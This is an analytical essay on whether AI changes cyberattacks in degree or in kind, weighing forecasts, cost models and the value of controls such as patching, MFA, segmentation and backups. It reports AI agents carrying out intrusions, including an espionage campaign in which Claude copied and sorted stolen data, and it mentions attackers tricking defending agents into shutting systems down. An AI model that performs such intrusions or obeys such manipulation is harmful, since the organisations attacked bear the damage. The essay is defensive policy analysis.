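Defaults only help on machines whose owners keep the maker's settings, and large organisations often change them. WannaCry spread through hospitals almost thirteen years after Windows began turning on its firewall by default, because office machines accept connections from one another and each hospital trust chose when to install patches. Public servers never got a comparable default.

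Outside controls have a mixed record. Spam and traffic filters remain in place for the next attacker, but an arrest or seizure removes one operator and leaves the method as cheap as before. Spam was back near its old level within months of McColo's disconnection, and the reported infrastructure of the Aisuru botnet more than doubled in the four months after its takedown. Kelihos, however, did not return after police caught its operator. Even lasting success against one method doesn't stop its users from switching to another. When exploit kits faded, some of their customers moved to email.

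Ransomware and mass exploitation of flaws that have no patch yet still do heavy damage, and no vendor can end either by changing a single setting. Ransomware affiliates look for the one login that a company forgot to protect. The Clop group found a flaw in MOVEit before a patch existed. Both kinds of attack depend on skilled searching, which AI agents have begun to do.

### The case for degree

Marcus Hutchins argues in his MalwareTech essay that companies will mostly face faster versions of existing attacks. He notes that the Morris worm spread by itself in 1988, that Slammer infections doubled every 8.5 seconds in 2003, and that Emotet had infected 1.6 million computers by its 2021 takedown. He writes that an empty server connected to the internet today would probably record hundreds of thousands of automated break-in attempts a day, some of them from copies of WannaCry that still circulate.

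Speed alone is clearly not new. But every copy of Slammer did the same thing, so a company could stop them all with one patch or one firewall rule. The experimental worm that Guan and colleagues built in 2026 worked out a separate attack for each machine. Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) had suggested that independent agents could demand more individual attention from defenders than worms and botnets, whose members mostly run copies of one program. To stop an agent that tries whatever it finds, a company has to close every hole.

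Hutchins is also right that breakout times were falling before generative AI, but CrowdStrike's figures are about equally consistent with AI having recently accelerated that trend and with AI having had no effect on it. He is willing to concede the point because his conclusion holds either way. Companies that relied on reacting to intruders were already losing to human attackers.

His claim that most criminals have no use for AI is weaker, though his reasons are sensible. Criminals can rent almost anything they need as a finished service, and language models are slow compared with ordinary code. WannaCry could have infected hundreds of machines in the time a chatbot takes to answer a greeting. He adds that news coverage exaggerates the trend, citing PromptLock, which made headlines as the first AI-powered ransomware but turned out to be a university research project.

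Hutchins has first-hand knowledge of criminal operations, but only of some groups. One case against his view is JADEPUFFER, an attack that Sysdig says an agent ran from beginning to end. The comparison with WannaCry also leaves out the tasks for which an attacker would want a language model. Scanning addresses was already fast, and Lohn expects the gains in work that is slow today, such as finding a flaw in a program without its source code. A large speed-up there matters even if the model takes seconds to answer.

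Hutchins's evidence on what AI can do has aged quickly. He uses the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview, which took over a simulated company network that nobody was defending in 3 of 10 attempts. He puts the cost of an attempt at $2,500 to $12,500, and so the cost of a success at roughly $8,000 to $42,000, enough for a gang to hire several people. The institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. At the bottom of his range, then, the model was cheaper only if the expert charged more than about $400 an hour.

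But within weeks, a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. If an attempt still cost the same, each success would cost about $4,000 to $21,000. An affiliate who keeps 80% of the median 2025 ransom gets about $47,700. Fewer than three in ten victims paid, so a successful attack would bring in about $13,700 on average if every payer paid the median. The model would therefore already be profitable over much of that cost range, at least against a network as poorly defended as the one in the test. The comparison is rough because real companies have defences and a few very large ransoms raise the average well above the median.

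The premise that holds up best is that basic security controls stop fast attacks too. Hutchins's main example is the theft of administrators' logins from a computer's memory, which NotPetya automated. Credential Guard, a Windows feature, moves those secrets into a protected area that the intruder can't read. Another Windows tool, LAPS, gives each machine its own administrator password. Because neither has to detect the attack or respond to it, an intruder who works in seconds gains no advantage over one who works in hours.

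The short baseline lists do not include those tools, or the segmentation and automatic isolation of infected machines that he also recommends. Hutchins calls his programme "the basics", but a firm could hold a Cyber Essentials certificate and lack most of it. His argument supports the view that AI differs in degree when attacks are measured against a stricter baseline than the one governments set for every organisation.

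He is relaxed about zero-days for a similar reason. An intruder who uses one still lands on a machine the company controls and has to take further steps there that the company can detect. That is true of an intruder who comes in through a laptop and wants the whole network, but not of the MOVEit thefts, where the files were on the machine Clop broke into and no further steps were needed. It is also doubtful for VPN gateways that can't run detection software.

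Officials have made the same case. Geller (2026), in *Don't let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn*, reported from the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in Washington on 8 September that Jason Bilnoski, a deputy assistant director in the FBI's Cyber Division, had said the measures that would have stopped past attacks would also stop those of the next 18 months. His forecast runs to March 2028. The FBI sees a great many break-ins, so it is a reasonable guide to what most attackers do now, but a weaker guide to what they will do with models that did not exist when it investigated those cases.

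CSIS concluded in spring 2026 that AI had brought "a change in timelines, not in type". It cites figures that help explain why basic security controls still matter so much. No malware was involved in 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025, and weaknesses in logins and accounts played a part in almost 90% of Palo Alto Networks' investigations. An attacker with a valid password does not need AI to find a flaw. But these figures describe the attacks of 2025, when finding a new flaw was still expensive.

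### The case for kind

In 2025, John Halstead of GovAI told Transformer, for its article *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, that his team favoured "the more cyber-chill takes", because past attacks had done little damage by global standards and the most serious ones demanded a very high level of skill. In their 2026 report, Halstead and Righetti ask what would happen if AI supplied that skill for one type of attack, the worm that destroys data.

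Halstead and Righetti argue that many people would release a destructive worm if they had an "elite exploit", but that hardly any of them can make one. Such an exploit runs the attacker's code on a distant machine, needs no action by the victim, gains at least administrator rights, and works on more than ten million systems. EternalBlue met all four conditions. The survey respondents put the number of individual professional hackers at 10,000 to 100,000. Halstead and Righetti think it highly likely, at 70 to 100% a year, that at least one of these hackers would launch a worm if able to. They base this mainly on the years before 2005, when lone hackers regularly launched worms.

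Prices are part of the evidence that few people can write elite exploits. Brokers, whose customers include state intelligence agencies, pay $1 million to $7 million for one, while a program that encrypts or wipes files sells for about $1,000. If tens of thousands of people could write elite exploits, their price would collapse. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on EternalBlue. Within about a month of its public release, someone built another worm, EternalRocks, from seven of the leaked NSA tools. It carried nothing destructive, and its author shut it down after press attention.

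The authors also present evidence against their view. Anybody could download the leaked exploits, yet both of the destructive worms that followed came from states, and even with a state behind it, WannaCry was full of mistakes. Writing a good worm must therefore take some skill too, and a hacker with only an exploit might fail. The authors answer that a model able to write elite exploits would probably also be good at the rest of the programming. That seems right, since the rest is easier.

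A pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute tested the argument on other people. In July and August 2025, eight experts and 13 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, estimated the risk in 2026 under two assumptions. In the first, AI made no further progress. In the second, a study at the end of 2025 found that an AI model anyone could download, with no safeguards, let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. A second round that winter had 13 superforecasters but only four experts.

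| Median estimate for 2026, first round | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, no further AI progress | About 12% | About 5% |
| The same, if AI supplies elite exploits | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, if AI supplies elite exploits | $67 billion | $33 billion |

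The ratios are more trustworthy than the dollar amounts, since the risk rises about three- to fivefold in every version of the estimate. Halstead and Righetti consider the baseline damage figures implausible, because the record since 2009 suggests damage of about $1 billion a year. Using their own model, which multiplies capability, willingness and damage, they estimate the extra harm at $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

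The sample is very small, and the authors chose experts they could easily reach, some of whom had commented on drafts. Before answering, the respondents also read a 16-page version of the report that left out the authors' estimates but presented the same threat model, so the agreement that exploits are the bottleneck is not fully independent.

The survey's median expert expected AI to reach the hypothetical level in 2031 or 2032, and its median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (the report's summary and main text differ by a year). Halstead and Righetti now write that these forecasts also look conservative. In 2026, Mythos Preview built exploits that had most of the four features. One took full control of servers running FreeBSD without any action by a user, but FreeBSD runs on far fewer than ten million systems. Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that a Mythos-level model with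 open weights and no safeguards would pass their test. The UK institute measured a gap of four to seven months between closed and open-weight models. If that gap also applied to the jump that Mythos Preview made in April, an open-weight model of equal ability would have arrived between August and November 2026, but the institute warned against assuming that it does.

A worm built on an elite exploit for an unknown flaw would meet the definition of a difference in kind, at least for patching. It would work against patched machines, unlike Code Red, Slammer, Blaster and WannaCry. Firewalls might still stop it, as they would have stopped WannaCry, if the flaw were in a service that outsiders have no reason to reach.

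### When an attack costs less per target

An attack can also change the threat by becoming cheaper, even if it defeats no security controls. Cormac Herley of Microsoft distinguished scalable attacks from targeted ones in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. Scalable attacks, such as spam, cost almost the same whether they reach a thousand people or a million, while targeted attacks need effort for each victim. A targeted attacker therefore reaches far fewer people and has to pick victims worth much more than average, which is possible only if wealth is concentrated and visible from outside.

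Herley and Dinei Florêncio used this to explain why so many careless people come to no harm. Their paper, *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), gives the example of a bank password based on a dog's name. An attacker who knows the dog's name may get into an occasional account, but finding the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts would yield. Many attacks that work well on one victim are not profitable on average, so they are not worth carrying out on a mass scale.

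Suppose that breaking into any target costs an attacker $10,000 in skilled labour and works one time in five. An attack is then worth trying only if the possible gain exceeds $50,000. If an AI agent does the same work for $100 and succeeds as often, that threshold falls to $500.

| Target | Number | Gain from a success | Average gain per attempt | Worth it at $10,000? | Worth it at $100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
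| Large companies | 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium-sized companies | 10,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 | No | Yes |
| Small firms | 200,000 | $2,000 | $400 | No | Yes |
| Households | 5 million | $100 | $20 | No | No |

The cost of an attack falls a hundredfold, and the number of targets worth attacking grows from 1,000 to 211,000. The small firms' defences are no worse than before, but the firms had unknowingly relied on a hacker's time being too expensive to spend on them.

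If every target adopts a control that cuts the success rate from one in five to one in 500, an attempt brings in an average of $4 from a small firm, $40 from a medium-sized company and $2,000 from a large one. At $100 per attempt, only the large companies are still worth attacking. At the old price of $10,000, the control would have made even them unprofitable. Cheaper attacks therefore leave baseline controls as valuable as ever for small firms but may make them insufficient for rich ones.

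In reality some costs would not fall, because a gang would still have to negotiate with victims and launder the money, and it can't do that for 200,000 firms at once. Repeated attempts on the same company are also less useful than the arithmetic implies if each fails for the same reason. Still, the example is relevant to ransomware, where the price of access to a victim had already dropped to a few hundred dollars and human labour was the main remaining cost.

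### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict, nine that defenders do, and 48 claims about the general character of such conflict. Lohn considered how AI might change each of them and found no single answer. Lohn calls the assessments preliminary, and the review dates from April 2025, before the first documented espionage campaign run largely by an AI agent.

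The main American catalogue of security measures is almost 500 pages long. The measures are often not difficult to carry out, but together they take a great deal of work, and small organisations have nobody to do it. An AI agent could do that work by checking settings, closing unused services and applying routine fixes. For firms that never followed the advice, the agent would act much like a secure default setting, and defaults have ended more waves of attacks than advice has. Nobody has yet shown such an effect across a large number of firms.

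Lohn expects AI to find flaws and write fixes faster, but writing the fix was rarely the slow step in patching. Administrators delay updates because an update may break something, so the larger gain may come from AI that tests updates against a company's own systems. AI also increases the amount of software that needs protecting. If a few models write much of it, the same mistake may appear in many products.

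Inside a network, a defender can run a large model on its own hardware and give it all the data it needs. An attacker has to use a model that the hijacked machines can run, or contact a remote server and risk detection. Guan and colleagues' worm reduces the defender's advantage because its model fits on a single graphics processor, though few office computers have one that large.

Lohn argues that, on balance, widely available tools that exploit known flaws may matter less in future, because defenders can automate protection against them, while tools that find new flaws could leave defenders struggling. If tools that find new flaws spread, ordinary criminals would have capabilities that only the most advanced states have now.

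Timing may matter more than the final balance between attackers and defenders. Halstead and Righetti think that a more capable model raises the risk for two weeks to three months after its release, since attackers can use new exploits while users are still installing patches. They expect defenders to benefit after six to twelve months, as software that its makers have checked with AI replaces the old versions. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, similarly told Transformer in 2025 that the long run favours defenders because they fix the flaws they find, but he called the interim "kind of scary".

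Giving defenders early access is one way to shorten that interim. The median respondents in the GovAI survey expected a four-month head start for vetted companies to lower the risk of a major worm, though several doubted four months would be enough. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, and a comparable model was in general use 23 days later. A head start also does not help the owner of a TV box whose maker never issues updates.

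### The controls one by one

For patching, whether AI differs in kind or in degree depends on whether a patch exists. If it does, AI mostly shortens the time defenders have to install it. Halstead and Righetti cite a test in which Mythos Preview built working exploits for 18 of 21 recent flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch. They also cite a Microsoft figure suggesting that 90% of patches reach Windows 10 users within a week, which is far better than most companies manage with their servers. If those users updated at an even pace, about 87% would still be exposed after one day.

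Until now, a firm that installed every patch on the day of its release was ahead of most attacks on flaws that already had a patch. In Mandiant's figures for 2023, 12% of the flaws first exploited after a patch was available were exploited within a day. An exploit that is ready in half an hour could reach even that firm before it patches. Whether this is a difference in kind depends on what "promptly" can reasonably mean, and same-day patching already goes beyond the guidance. The remaining protection is to install updates automatically or to keep the service out of the attacker's reach.

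Fully applying baseline controls is not enough when no patch exists, but this was already true for MOVEit's customers in 2023. AI would make such attacks more frequent. So far, the flaws that AI systems are known to have found come from tests, and no documented mass attack has used one. The closest case is the BlueMoon kit, which researchers suspect was built with AI, but its known users were espionage groups.

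Any form of MFA stops a bot that tries leaked passwords, whether or not an AI system runs it. Phishing can get past some forms, because attackers can relay certain codes. In Google's study, bulk phishers got past text-message codes 4% of the time. If ten employees of a firm typed their password and code into an ordinary fake page, the chance that at least one account would be compromised is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 34%. Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-written messages. If the number of employees who fell for the page rose by the same factor, to 45, the chance would be 1 − 0.96⁴⁵, or 84%.

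This is by definition a difference in degree, since each code is as strong as before. But a firm that would probably have escaped before now probably won't. Passkeys and security keys remove the problem, however well an AI system writes the message.

Segmentation blocks an intruder's route through a network, so it should work against a fast intruder as well as a slow one. But the barriers are software, which can have flaws. Attackers took control of firewalls through the PHP2Shell flaws in November 2026, and an AI system that finds such flaws cheaply could open a path that the network's owner had closed. CSIS recommends that companies expect any one control to fail and put another behind it, since many of Mythos Preview's most serious exploits relied on a series of steps that all had to succeed.

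How far that helps can be estimated. If each of *n* independent layers fails with probability *p*, one attempt gets through all of them with probability *p*ⁿ, and at least one of *N* attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)^*N*

| Layers, each failing one time in ten | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 63% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 1% |

If layers of defense were independent, a hundredfold increase in attempts would turn a safe network into one that would probably be breached, and two more layers would restore the original safety. Real layers are less independent. An attacker with one stolen administrator login may get through several at once, so limits on accounts matter as much as the number of layers. The short baseline lists leave out segmentation, so a firm that fully applies them may have fewer layers than it needs.

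Backups are the control that AI affects least. No program can reach a copy on an unplugged drive, and restoring it takes the same time whether a person or an AI encrypted the originals. Connected copies are in more danger, because an AI agent can search a network for backups faster than a person can. AI also makes the threat to publish stolen files more useful to criminals. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed, Claude copied and sorted a database in two to six hours, and criminals who can sort files that quickly can find the embarrassing ones in every victim's data. Backups never protected against that threat, so AI has only reduced the work needed to carry it out.

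Faster attacks weaken human response more than any other control. A team that could disconnect a machine within an hour of an alert would have been fast enough to stop the average intruder of 2021, but too slow for the average intruder of 2025. Even when fully applied, human response is no longer enough by itself. But AI did not start this trend. Slammer spread faster than any administrator could respond in 2003, and breakout times fell for years while people carried out the intrusions. The short lists of baseline controls also never required every organisation to keep analysts on watch.

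Hutchins expects defensive AI to help less than its sellers promise, partly because much of the delay comes after someone has analysed the alert. The defending system also has a harder job. It has to work out where the intruder is, what has been stolen and whether a response would break something, while the attacker's program only has to check whether its last step worked. He instead proposes automatic isolation, which doesn't require AI, for the many kinds of alert that are rarely false.

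Lohn is more hopeful about AI here, because agents that investigate alerts would let companies make their alarms more sensitive. But Lohn also warns that an attacker might cause disruption by tricking a defending agent into shutting down healthy systems.
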